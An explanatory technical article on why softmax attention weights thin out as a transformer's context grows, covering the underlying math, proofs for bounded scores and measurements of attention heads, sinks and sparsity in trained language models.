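# Why softmax attention thins out as the context grows, and what a significant attention weight then is

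## How does softmax attention divide its weight among tokens?

Attention dilution is the fall in the share of attention that a transformer gives to any one token as the text grows longer. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced them for machine translation. They use the softmax function to split a total attention weight of one among all the tokens that the network can draw on at a given point. The total stays at one whether there are ten tokens or a million. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting loss of focus dispersion, and *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) calls it attention fading.

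### Tokens, layers and heads

A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for their English–German system. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in their base model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately, and an attention step, through which the vector at one position takes in information from other positions. The word "she" on page 200 can therefore pick up information from a name on page 3 only through attention.

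Each layer runs the attention step several times in parallel, and each parallel copy is called a head. The 2017 base model had eight heads per layer. Each head has its own three learned matrices, which convert every token's vector into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the position collecting information is matched against the keys of the positions it can collect from, and the values of those positions are the information itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likens this to a memory in which a request finds contents by matching their addresses.

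To measure how well a token matches, the head multiplies the query and that token's key entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives their dot product. It then divides the sum by the square root of d, the number of entries in the query. The result is the token's score, which many papers call a logit.

In language models that write from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax converts into weights of exactly zero. The tenth token of a document therefore divides its attention among ten tokens, and the hundred-thousandth among a hundred thousand. This count is the context length, n. It grows by one with every token, so it varies within a document as well as between short and long ones.

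The dot product alone does not depend on word order. Most large models now add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a two-dimensional vector, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The rotations affect the dot product only through the difference between the query's and key's angles, so a score depends on what the two tokens contain and how far apart they are, but not on their absolute positions.

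### Why the square root?

Vaswani and colleagues explain the division with an example in which the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two such entries also has mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product is a sum of d of these products, and the variances of independent terms add, so it has variance d and standard deviation √d. The queries and keys in each of their heads had 64 entries, so a typical dot product would be about 8 in size.

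Softmax exponentiates the scores, so if the undivided scores of two tokens differ by 8, one gets about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Dividing the scores by 8 shrinks the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7. When nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes in the scores barely change the weights, and training has almost no gradient (the signal used to choose the direction in which to adjust the matrices). Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why, in an earlier comparison, undivided dot products did worse than a rival way of computing scores once d was large. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the same explanation and places the problem early in training.

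The argument doesn't involve the number of tokens, so a head with 64 entries divides its scores by 8 whether it has ten tokens before it or a million.

The division also doesn't limit how large scores can become. The assumption of unit variance describes a network near the start of training, and a trained head can depart from it. *Sessa* (2026), which proposes a new attention architecture, shows in a corollary that multiplying every query and key by a common factor c multiplies every score by c², so a head can become arbitrarily sharp without any change to the divisor.

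### From scores to weights

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. For a token i with score sᵢ among n tokens, the attention weight is

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)].

The weights sum to one and are all positive, so even a token with a very low score gets a small weight. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the weights, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator, so only differences between scores matter. The ratio between two tokens' weights is e raised to the difference of their scores. A token that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and a token that scores 5 higher gets about 148 times its weight.

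The head then multiplies each token's value vector by the token's weight and adds up the results. This weighted sum is the head's output at that position. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads and multiplies them by one more learned matrix to produce its own output.

Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot attend to nothing. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models put a surprising amount of weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is that a head must put unneeded weight somewhere, and the first tokens are suitable because nearly every later token can attend to them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink only if it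 both receives a high weight and carries little information. Some developers add an empty slot to absorb the surplus weight, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still draw substantial weight in one such model, DeepSeek-V4.

Multiplying all the scores by a factor β before softmax makes the division of weight sharper or flatter, because it scales every difference between scores by β. This factor is called the inverse temperature, a name from statistical physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over energy levels. Standard attention has β = 1. At β = 0 all tokens get the same weight, and as β increases without limit, all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. Some researchers, including Veličković and colleagues, instead divide the scores by a temperature, which equals 1/β.

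### How to measure the spread

The simplest baseline for judging a weight is 1/n, the weight each of n tokens would get if the head spread its attention evenly. A weight of 0.001 is negligible among four tokens, where the baseline is 0.25, but it is a thousand times the baseline among a million tokens, where the baseline is 0.000001.

Attention entropy describes all of a head's weights with one number, the Shannon entropy H = −(a₁ log a₁ + … + aₙ log aₙ), using natural logarithms. When one token gets all the weight, H is 0. When all n tokens get 1/n, each term contributes (1/n) log n, so H is log n, its maximum. This maximum grows with the context, from 1.39 for four tokens to 6.9 for a thousand and 13.8 for a million. An entropy of 6 is therefore close to an even spread for a thousand tokens but far from one for a million. To make heads comparable across input sizes, *Inducing Spatial Locality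 in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, which puts every head on a scale from about 0 to 1.

Entropy is hard to picture, so many researchers prefer to convert it into an effective number of tokens, which is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same spread. One version is the exponential of the entropy, exp(H). An entropy of 6 corresponds to about 403 tokens. Another version is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Wang and colleagues call the quantity effective length and take it from a family of measures that statisticians devised to calculate how many independent samples a weighted sample is equivalent to. These measures differ in the power to which they raise the weights. A power of 2 gives the sum-of-squares version, and the formula approaches exp(H) as the power approaches 1. Both versions equal 1 when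 a single token has all the weight, and n when the weight is spread evenly over n tokens.

Between those extremes, the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a head puts half its weight on one token and spreads the other half evenly over a million others. The sum of squares is almost exactly 0.25, because the squares of the tiny weights add up to almost nothing, so the effective number is 4. The entropy of the same weights is 7.6, and taking its exponential gives an effective number of 2,000. The first figure mostly reflects the large weights, while the second also reflects the long tail of small ones, so an "effective number" of tokens in a long context means little unless one knows which formula produced it.

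### Four tokens by hand

Suppose a head has four tokens before it. One is the target token, the one it should attend to for the task at hand, with a score of +3. The other three have scores of −2. The target's score margin, its lead over the next-highest score, is 5. Nakanishi uses the same two scores to illustrate softmax. A margin of 5 is plausible, though on the generous side. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. A target's margin can never exceed the gap in its head, and in a real head it will often be well below it.

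The exponential of the target's score, 3, is 20.09, and that of each other token's score, −2, is 0.135. The denominator is 20.09 + 3 × 0.135 = 20.49. The target's weight is 20.09 / 20.49, or 0.980, and each of the others gets 0.0066. If some entry of the value vectors is 1 for the target and 0 for the rest, the head's output in that entry is 0.98, close to the target's value of 1.

The target contributes −0.980 × log 0.980 = 0.020 to the entropy and the three other tokens together contribute 0.099. The total is 0.119, and the maximum for four tokens is 1.39. Five sixths of the entropy comes from the three tokens that together hold only 2% of the weight. The effective number of tokens is exp(0.119) = 1.13 by the first formula. The squared weights sum to 0.961, so the second formula gives 1/0.961 = 1.04.

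Halving β changes the scores to +1.5 and −1, which reduces the margin to 2.5. The target's weight is then 12 times each competitor's, down from 148 times.

| β | Target's weight | Weight of each other token | Entropy | Effective number, exp(H) | Effective number, 1 / sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.0066 | 0.119 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.066 | 0.714 | 2.04 | 1.52 |
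| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 | 4 |

At half the inverse temperature, the target still gets most of the weight, but the competitors' combined share rises from 2% to 20%, and that much of the output now comes from tokens unrelated to the task.

In this example, attention lost focus because the scores changed. It can also lose focus when the text gets longer and the existing scores stay the same. With β back at 1, each additional token with a score of −2 adds 0.135 to the denominator, while the target's numerator stays at 20.09. The target's weight therefore falls from 0.98 as the text grows to include thousands or even a million such tokens.

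## Why must a token's weight shrink as the context grows?

The four-token example extends to any length. Suppose a head divides its attention among n tokens, one of which is the target, and the other n − 1 all score Δ lower. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the target's score gives

target's weight = 1 / [1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)].

The 1 in the denominator is the target's contribution, and each competitor adds e^(−Δ). When the margin Δ is 5, each competitor adds 0.0067, so more than about 148 competitors together outweigh the target. The target's weight falls to about 0.13 at a thousand tokens and 0.00015 at a million.

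A larger margin delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. The target keeps half the weight when the competitors' total equals 1, which requires a margin of log(n − 1). Each doubling of the context raises this margin by about 0.69. At any context length, keeping 90% of the weight requires a margin 2.2 higher than keeping half.

| Context length | Target's weight, margin 5 | Target's weight, margin 10 | Target's weight, margin 15 | Margin needed for a weight of one half |
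|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 0.957 | 0.9997 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0146 | 0.688 | 0.997 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.181 | 0.970 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.022 | 0.766 | 13.8 |

The target stays as easy to distinguish from any one competitor as the context grows. Its weight is 3.9 times the uniform baseline among four tokens and 148 times the baseline among a million. But a token with a weight of 0.00015 contributes only 0.015% of its value vector to the head's output, however far that weight is above the baseline.

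Real competitors have different scores. Each adds e^(−d) to the denominator, where d is the target's score minus its own, so a few close competitors can add more than a large number of distant ones. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that, in the 1–2% of heads that retrieve information from the context, the scores of "hard" distractors were 5.83 closer to the target's than those of "easy" ones. Each hard token therefore added about 340 times as much to the denominator. If one distractor token in ten is hard, the hard ones account for 97% of what the distractors add. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) likewise attributes most of the retrieval loss that grows with length to competing content.

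How fast a weight falls therefore depends on what the added text contains. But *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that the target's weight tends to zero whenever a constant fraction of the tokens have scores within a fixed distance of the target's score. In the worst case, retrieval then needs a margin that grows like log n, as in the one-target formula.

### A proof for scores within a fixed range

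Every additional token lowers the weight of all the others, but those weights can level off above zero. *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the first token's score is 0 and the j-th token's score is −2 log j. The exponentials are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The first token therefore keeps more than 60% of the weight however many tokens follow.

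That example works only because the scores fall without limit. Veličković and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every score lies between two constants, m and M, which stay the same as the context grows. The numerator of any token's weight is then at most e^M, and the denominator is a sum of n terms, each at least e^m. No weight can therefore exceed e^M/(n·e^m) = e^δ/n, where δ = M − m. Swapping the roles of m and M shows that no weight can be smaller than e^(−δ)/n. Both bounds tend to zero as n grows, so every weight does too. If the scores have an inverse temperature β, the same proof holds with βδ in place of δ.

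Nakanishi derives a tighter upper bound by keeping the top token's term separate in the denominator. The largest weight is then at most 1 / [1 + (n − 1)e^(−δ)], which is the one-target formula with δ as the margin. So for a given range, attention is most concentrated when one target is at the top of the range and all its competitors are at the bottom.

The proof relies on few properties of softmax. Tran and colleagues extend it to any continuous, positive function in place of the exponential, which covers "linear" attention, a variant that needs less compute and uses the query-key products directly. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for smooth functions, provided the function does not depend on the number of tokens. A β that grows with log n breaks this condition.

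The argument also doesn't need a limit on every individual score. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies prefixes, short blocks of tokens placed before a text to control its tone or topic. It shows that a prefix's total weight falls at least as fast as a constant divided by n if the average exponentiated score of its tokens is at most a fixed multiple of the average for the rest. A few scores can be extreme as long as the averages meet this condition. In the paper's measurements, attention on the prefix closely followed a constant-over-n curve as the model wrote more text.

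### From one head to a whole transformer

In the first layer, a token's query and key depend only on the token and perhaps its position. In later layers they also depend on the preceding text, so a longer text might widen the range of scores. Veličković and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary is finite, the range stays bounded however long the text is.

Their argument bounds the vectors one layer at a time. A finite vocabulary gives the first layer a finite set of possible vectors, all within a bounded region. A feed-forward network is continuous, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another one. Attention produces weighted averages of value vectors, and an average can't be more extreme than the vectors it averages, however many there are. Repeating this for each layer confines every query and key to a region that depends on the model's parameters but not on the length of the text.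 Their dot products therefore have a fixed range δ, and the lemma applies to every head that attends to the whole context. Once n exceeds e^δ/ε, every weight in such a head is below ε.

The layers in this theorem are simpler than those in actual models, with no residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and no position encoding. Residual connections don't change the conclusion, because the sum of two vectors from bounded regions also lies in a bounded region. RoPE doesn't change it either, because it rotates vectors without changing their lengths, and a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths.

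Veličković and colleagues also prove that dilution eventually causes errors in a task where a single head must identify the highest-ranked item in a list. They compare a list containing one high item and many copies of a lower one with a list containing only copies of the lower item. Once the high item's weight is too small for the computer's number format to register, the head produces the same output for both lists, so at least one answer must be wrong. The proof requires only that the high item's weight tends to zero, so it would still hold if that weight fell like (log n)/n while the others fell like 1/n.

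Dilution can worsen with depth. When a head spreads its attention widely, its output approaches an average of the value vectors. If all the heads in a layer do this, in a model where tokens attend in both directions and there are no residual connections, every position receives the same vector. All scores in the next layer are then equal, so its heads can only compute averages too. This doesn't happen in models that write from left to right or in models with residual connections, because their positions keep different vectors and later layers can amplify the differences. Veličković and colleagues still expect dilution in one layer to narrow the range of scores in the next.

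### Vanishing weights need not be equal weights

If the scores stay within a fixed range as the context length n grows, every weight tends to zero and the entropy divided by log n tends to one, but the distribution of weights doesn't necessarily tend to uniform. Papers on dilution often treat these three claims as interchangeable.

The ceiling on the weights also means that the ratio of the entropy H to its maximum, log n, tends to one as n grows. Entropy is the average of −log aᵢ, with each token counted in proportion to its weight. Since no weight exceeds e^δ/n, every −log aᵢ is at least log n − δ, and so is their average. H is therefore at most δ below log n, and because δ is fixed, δ/log n tends to zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, call this complete dispersion and prove that softmax shows it for any scores within a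 fixed range.

The distribution need not become uniform as the context grows. Suppose half the tokens score 0 and the other half score 1. The denominator is (n/2)(1 + e), so each low-scoring token gets 0.54/n and each high-scoring one gets 1.46/n, compared with 1/n under uniform attention. For every n, the high-scoring half holds 73% of the weight, and the entropy H is 0.111 below its maximum, log n. H/log n still rises from 0.984 at a thousand tokens to 0.992 at a million, but only because log n grows.

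Several papers claim a stronger result than they prove. Vasylenko and colleagues say that softmax weights must approach a uniform distribution, but their proof concerns the entropy ratio. Tran and colleagues claim in their abstract that a query assigns equal weights to all keys in the limit, but they prove only that each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Mudarisov and colleagues write that weights "collapse toward 1/L", where L is the context length, but their lemma places each weight between two different constants divided by L.

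Relevant tokens can keep their combined weight as the context grows if they make up a fixed proportion of the text. Suppose 1% of the tokens are relevant and score 5 higher than the rest. Together they get 60% of the weight whether the context has a thousand tokens or a million, because their number grows in proportion to the number of other tokens. If the relevant information is a single sentence of fixed length, its share of the weight tends to zero. Dilution is therefore a problem for finding one fact in a long document, but much less of a problem for judging what language the document is in.

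### When the scores are random

Researchers often model the scores as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. We can set the mean to zero, since adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax weights. The entropy has a simple formula under this model.

The average of e^s over Gaussian scores is e^(σ²/2), so the denominator is about n·e^(σ²/2), and its logarithm is log n + σ²/2. Since −log aᵢ equals this logarithm minus the token's score, the entropy equals the logarithm of the denominator minus the attention-weighted average score. To find that average, multiply the bell curve by e^s. This moves the curve up by σ² without changing its shape, so the weighted average is σ². Subtracting gives

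H ≈ log n + σ²/2 − σ² = log n − σ²/2.

With σ = 2, the entropy is about 2 below its maximum, so the effective number of tokens, exp(H), is about 13.5% of the context, or 135,000 out of a million. Calculating the effective number from the sum of squared weights instead gives n·e^(−σ²), or about 18,000, which is still far more than one.

The formula holds only while σ² is below 2 log n. Most of the weight falls on tokens with scores near σ², and there are roughly n·e^(−σ²/2) such tokens. When σ² exceeds 2 log n, this number drops below one, so a typical text contains no scores high enough to produce the average the derivation relies on. The few highest-scoring tokens then take most of the weight, and the entropy stops growing with n. The threshold for σ is 3.7 at a thousand tokens and 5.3 at a million.

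The same calculation appears in physics in the random energy model, a simplified description of disordered materials. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) applies it to attention and places the transition at β = √(2 log n)/σ, which is the same threshold solved for β. The change is gradual in small contexts. In simulations with 16, 64 and 256 keys, *Attention over noisy examples* (2026) reports an effective number of 3 to 6 at the threshold and about 2 at twice the threshold.

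Because the threshold rises with n, a head with fixed σ eventually falls below it, and its attention becomes diffuse. A head with σ = 5 concentrates its weight on a few tokens at 10,000 tokens but falls below the threshold at about 270,000. The lemma for a fixed range doesn't cover this case, since Gaussian scores have no upper or lower limit. Vasylenko and colleagues note that the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n such scores grows like 2σ√(2 log n). This is slower than log n, so the softmax denominator grows faster than the exponential of the highest score, and that score's weight still tends to zero.

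The Gaussian model also shows why having the highest score doesn't guarantee a target a large weight. With σ = 2 and a million competitors, the highest competing score is typically a little under 10, but the logarithm of the sum of the competitors' exponentiated scores is 15.8. A target therefore needs a score of 15.8 to hold half the weight, about 6 above the highest competing score. With equal competitors, it needed a margin of 13.8. The margin is smaller here because the highest competing score is far above the average, so a figure for the necessary margin is hard to interpret without the distribution of the other scores.

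*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test of the independent-Gaussian assumption on a language model with 272 heads. The prompts hid a secret code among distractor sentences, and the researchers added up each head's attention to each distractor. The assumption did not fit exactly, and it failed in different ways at different context lengths. This is indirect evidence about individual scores, because the test used totals for whole sentences.

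The independence assumption is also questionable, since neighbouring words and repeated passages tend to get similar scores. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) shows that positive correlation among a fixed number of Gaussian distractors lowers, on average, the logarithm of their total contribution to the softmax denominator. Adding duplicates raises it, because each copy adds another term. A real head's entropy can therefore be above or below log n − σ²/2, though the formula is still a useful benchmark.

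### What the theorem leaves open at a million tokens

The theorem guarantees that dilution happens eventually, but its ceiling of e^δ/n on any weight is informative only when n is larger than e^δ. For δ = 20, n must exceed about 485 million tokens. At a million tokens and the same δ, Nakanishi's tighter ceiling still allows one token to have 99.8% of the weight. Whether dilution matters at that length depends on the range of scores in trained models.

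Veličković and colleagues measured average score ranges of 5.7 and 5.8 in Gemma, but the range varied widely between heads, from 2.3 to 14.8 in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 0.09 to 32.7 in the 7-billion-parameter model. If these ranges stayed the same at a million tokens, a head with an average range could give a single token at most about 0.03% of its weight. The head with the widest range could still give one token up to 72% in the smaller model and almost 100% in the larger one. A few such heads might be enough to find a fact, so the average range doesn't show whether a model can find it.

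These measurements come from a single code file, while the theorem's δ must cover every text the model could receive. Longer or more varied text has more chances to produce extreme scores, so the true δ is probably larger. A larger δ makes the theorem weaker at any given length.

Tran and colleagues compare Gemma with an image model, MILA. The ratio corresponding to e^δ averaged 280,000 for MILA, and they give an average of 295 for language models. They suggest that dilution may therefore set in at much smaller token counts in language models. The gap is smaller than it looks, because 295 is the exponential of the smaller Gemma model's average range, and the average of the exponentials would be higher.

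Training could in principle widen the ranges, but a wide range requires large parameters. Veličković and colleagues prove that δ can't exceed a limit set by the lengths of the input vectors and by how much the query and key matrices can stretch them. They suggest that training keeps ranges moderate because errors in the training data discourage arbitrarily large parameters, and because a head that is already sharp gets little gradient to push the other tokens' scores lower. Larger parameters also encourage overfitting, which makes it more likely that the wrong token gets the highest score.

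Some designs avoid the theorem by breaking its assumptions, for example with a position penalty that grows without limit. ALiBi, which Vasylenko and colleagues use in their experiments, subtracts from each token's score an amount proportional to the token's distance. If the penalty is 0.5 per token and the scores are otherwise equal, the nearest token keeps 39% of the weight at any context length. But a token only 20 places back gets less than 0.002%, so the penalty protects recent tokens by suppressing distant ones.

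An attention window lets each token attend only to a fixed number of others, which stops n from growing inside the head. Tran and colleagues point out that the head then can't attend to anything outside its window.

Hard selection lets a head attend to any token in the text but gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero. If a head keeps only its k highest-scoring tokens, its entropy can't exceed log k, as Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) note in *DashAttention*. Vasylenko and colleagues instead replace softmax with α-entmax, which computes a cutoff from the scores and gives zero weight to every token below it. Adding a token that scores below the cutoff leaves all the other weights unchanged, whereas softmax would lower them. Neither method helps if enough competitors outscore the target, because the target may then get zero weight too.

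## Does attention flatten in trained language models?

In trained language models, some heads spread their attention more widely as the context grows, while others keep most of their weight on one or two tokens. The token with most of the weight is often a sink, so concentrated attention doesn't always mean that a head is attending to relevant information. The clearest flattening appears when researchers run a small model on inputs longer than any in its training data.

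### A head trained on 16 items

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave the first demonstration in *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper. They trained a network with a single attention head to find the item with the highest value in a set and report one of that item's features. To do this reliably, the head has to put nearly all its weight on that item. They trained the network on sets of at most 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384, with values from the same distribution.

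At the set sizes used in training, the head focused sharply on the highest item. As the sets doubled in size, its weight spread out and approached an even split across the items. The network was right 81.3% of the time at 256 items. With an adjustment that sharpens softmax when entropy is high, accuracy still fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 57.7% at 1,024 and 14.0% at 16,384. The unadjusted network did worse at 16,384 items.

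Dilution was only one cause of these errors. In a larger set, the second-highest value usually lies closer to the highest, which shrinks the score margin and makes the task harder. Veličković and colleagues also note that the wrong item can get the highest score, and then sharpening makes the error worse. Their adjustment added only 0.8 percentage points at 256 items, though a better-tuned one might have added more.

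They then looked for the same effect in Gemma 2B. They asked the model for the maximum of a sequence, varied the sequence's length, and plotted the entropy of the first layer's attention heads. They present the plots as evidence of dispersion in a real language model. But rising entropy doesn't show that a head has stopped focusing on its target, since a head that averages over the whole sequence should have higher entropy when the sequence is longer. Several later studies also found the first layer's heads unusually diffuse, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the network.

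### How fast does the weight fall?

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, directly measured the attention weight on the target token. They trained a single head with RoPE to copy the token one, two or three places before the last one. The training texts had 8 to 16 tokens and the test texts up to 48. In every run and at every length, the head gave its highest average weight to the correct position, but that weight fell as the text grew.

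If every competitor scores the same amount below the target, plotting 1 divided by the target's weight against n − 1 gives a straight line with an intercept of 1. Singh and colleagues fitted such lines to their measurements. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The last column is calculated from the fitted values.

| Target's distance from the last token | R² | Intercept | Slope | Implied weight at 48 tokens |
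|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.914 | 0.82 | 0.0220 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.926 | 1.06 | 0.0067 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.943 | 1.00 | 0.0096 | 0.69 |

A slope of 0.0096 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6 over equal competitors. At that slope, the target's weight would fall below half at about 105 tokens and to 1% at 10,000. The R² values are high, but they come from only seven lengths between 12 and 48 tokens, and other smoothly falling curves might fit about as well. The line for a distance of 1 also can't hold at very short lengths, because its intercept of 0.82 implies a weight above one there.

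Errors did not always increase when the target lost attention weight. With the target one place back, accuracy fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48. But a model with two layers and four heads per layer, which had to copy tokens from three places back, still made no errors at 48 tokens. The target needs only enough weight to outweigh the other tokens in the final prediction.

The same study shows why poor results beyond the training length aren't enough to prove dilution. Singh and colleagues also trained a head that used a separate learned vector for each absolute position instead of RoPE. Its accuracy dropped to about 7% on longer texts, close to the 5% expected from guessing, because training had never adjusted the vectors for the new positions. That head attended to the wrong place, while the RoPE head still found the right place but gave it less weight.

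Yang and colleagues found a similar decline in language models at lengths within their training range. They steered GPT-2 Medium, which has a context window of 1,024 tokens, with prefixes such as "Very positive:" and let it write up to 512 tokens. They fitted curves of the form constant/n to the prefix's total attention weight and report a high average R². Attention to the prefix also fell steadily in LLaMA-2 7B.

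The steering weakened as well. For one method, when outputs grew from 256 to 512 tokens, the share of second halves with the requested sentiment fell from 91.8% to 74.9%, while the share of first halves fell only from 94.3% to 92.5%. To test whether attention was responsible, Yang and colleagues raised the prefix's scores by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the length. With the simplest steering method, this increased accuracy from 64.6% to 73.3% at 512 tokens.

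This intervention shows that attention to the prefix affects the output, but it is weaker evidence that the decline in attention with length caused the loss of control. At 256 tokens, a fixed boost that ignored length raised the same method's accuracy from 68.1% to 79.1%, while the length-dependent boost raised it to 76.9%. The extra attention may have made the prefix more influential than it was at any length. Both boosts also made the text less fluent by the study's automatic measure.

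### Heads in the same model behave differently

In their AdaRoPE paper, Wang and colleagues used the sum-of-squares formula to calculate the effective number of tokens for heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,024 samples of educational web text. For head 13 in layer 0, the first layer, the effective number was a few hundred and grew roughly in proportion to the context. For head 17 in layer 29, it stayed near 1 to 2 as the context grew.

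The Gaussian model predicts proportional growth for a head whose scores keep the same spread, because the effective number is then a fixed fraction of n. The layer-29 head behaves very differently. An effective number of 2 or less means that one token has at least half the weight, since the sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest weight. We can't tell from the effective number which token that is, or whether it is relevant.

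Wang and colleagues chose these two heads to illustrate a contrast, so the pair doesn't show how common each kind is. They argue that both patterns can be useful, because a head that retrieves one fact needs a low and constant effective number, while a head that gathers information from the whole text needs one that grows. Flattening is therefore a fault only in heads that need to stay focused.

Other measurements also show large differences between heads. *From Rigid to Dynamic*, a 2026 paper on adaptive inference, describes "rigid" heads whose entropy stays below a tiny value such as 0.00001 for every query. At that entropy, at least 99.999% of the weight is on one token. In the heads it calls "dynamic", entropy changes from query to query, so an average over queries can hide individual queries where attention is sharply focused.

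These differences seem to persist in long contexts. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) measured how far back each head of Qwen2.5-7B attends on average, at context lengths from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, and found that the pattern across heads stayed largely the same. But average distance doesn't measure concentration. A head can have a large average distance because it spreads its weight over the whole text, or because it puts most of that weight on a sink at the beginning.

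The most diffuse heads tend to be in the first layers. *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts of 8,000 tokens. In later layers, the 1,024 tokens with the most weight in one head also held much of the weight in other heads. In the first layer, attention was too spread out for 1,024 tokens to hold as much. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that a few of the 4,000 tokens held 75% of the weight, especially in deeper layers, while attention in layer 1 was more spread out. The Gemma plots therefore come from the part of a model where diffuse attention is easiest to find.

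### How much weight goes to the first token?

Xiao and colleagues measured how much attention weight the 4,096th token of a text gives to the first token in Llama-2-7B. Averaged over 256 texts, the first token often received more than half the total, except in the bottom two layers. Half the weight is about 2,000 times the uniform baseline at that length. Llama-2's training texts were 4,096 tokens long, so this measurement is at the upper end of the training range.

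The first tokens serve as a sink almost regardless of their content. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book while letting it attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity dropped to 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60.

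Sinks can be diluted too. A token with half the weight among 4,096 tokens has a margin of about 8.3 over equal competitors. If that margin stayed the same, the token's weight would fall to 11% at 32,768 tokens and 0.4% at a million. To keep half the weight, a sink needs a larger margin as the context grows. The prefixes in Yang and colleagues' experiments were at the start of the text, where sinks usually form, and they still lost weight as the text grew.

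### How many tokens hold most of the weight?

Counting the tokens that matter can help engineers make attention faster, because a model can skip the rest. *DisSparse* (Nazaraliyev, Sadredini and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that the number of tokens needed to reach 95% of the weight in Llama-3.1-8B varied greatly between layers and heads and from one generated token to the next. The paper also cites a finding that a fixed budget of tokens missed the intended share of the weight in more than 20% of heads. *SPARTA* (2026) plots the median number of tokens covering 90% of the weight in each head of BitCPM-3B at 32,000 tokens, and likewise argues for a budget that adapts to the spread of attention.

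No single count therefore describes a model, but the *ProxyAttn* experiments give an idea of the overall share. Wang and colleagues tested two models on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, with inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. For each head, they estimated how many blocks of tokens were needed to reach a chosen fraction of the attention weight. They skipped the other blocks while the model read the prompt, but used full attention while it wrote its answer.

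| Model | Target share of weight | Attention skipped | Average score | Score with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 80% | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95% | 69% | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 90% | 74% | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 95% | 61% | 87.3 | 87.9 |

The models could evidently do without most of the low-weight blocks. But keeping 31% of a 128,000-token context still leaves about 40,000 tokens. Part of that number comes from selecting whole blocks, since keeping one important token means keeping the rest of its block. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that using blocks of 16 tokens roughly doubled the number of tokens needed in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Even allowing for this, "sparse" attention can involve thousands of tokens. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026),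 which studies models with 0.6 billion parameters at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, uses the top 10,000 positions as a rough cutoff between higher-attention tokens and the low-attention tail.

A high share of skipped tokens is also compatible with dilution. *FlexPrefill* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could skip a larger share of its attention at 256,000 tokens (beyond its 128,000-token window) than at 64,000. If the share a head must keep fell from 20% to 10% over that range, the number of tokens it must keep would still double, from 12,800 to 25,600, and their average weight would halve.

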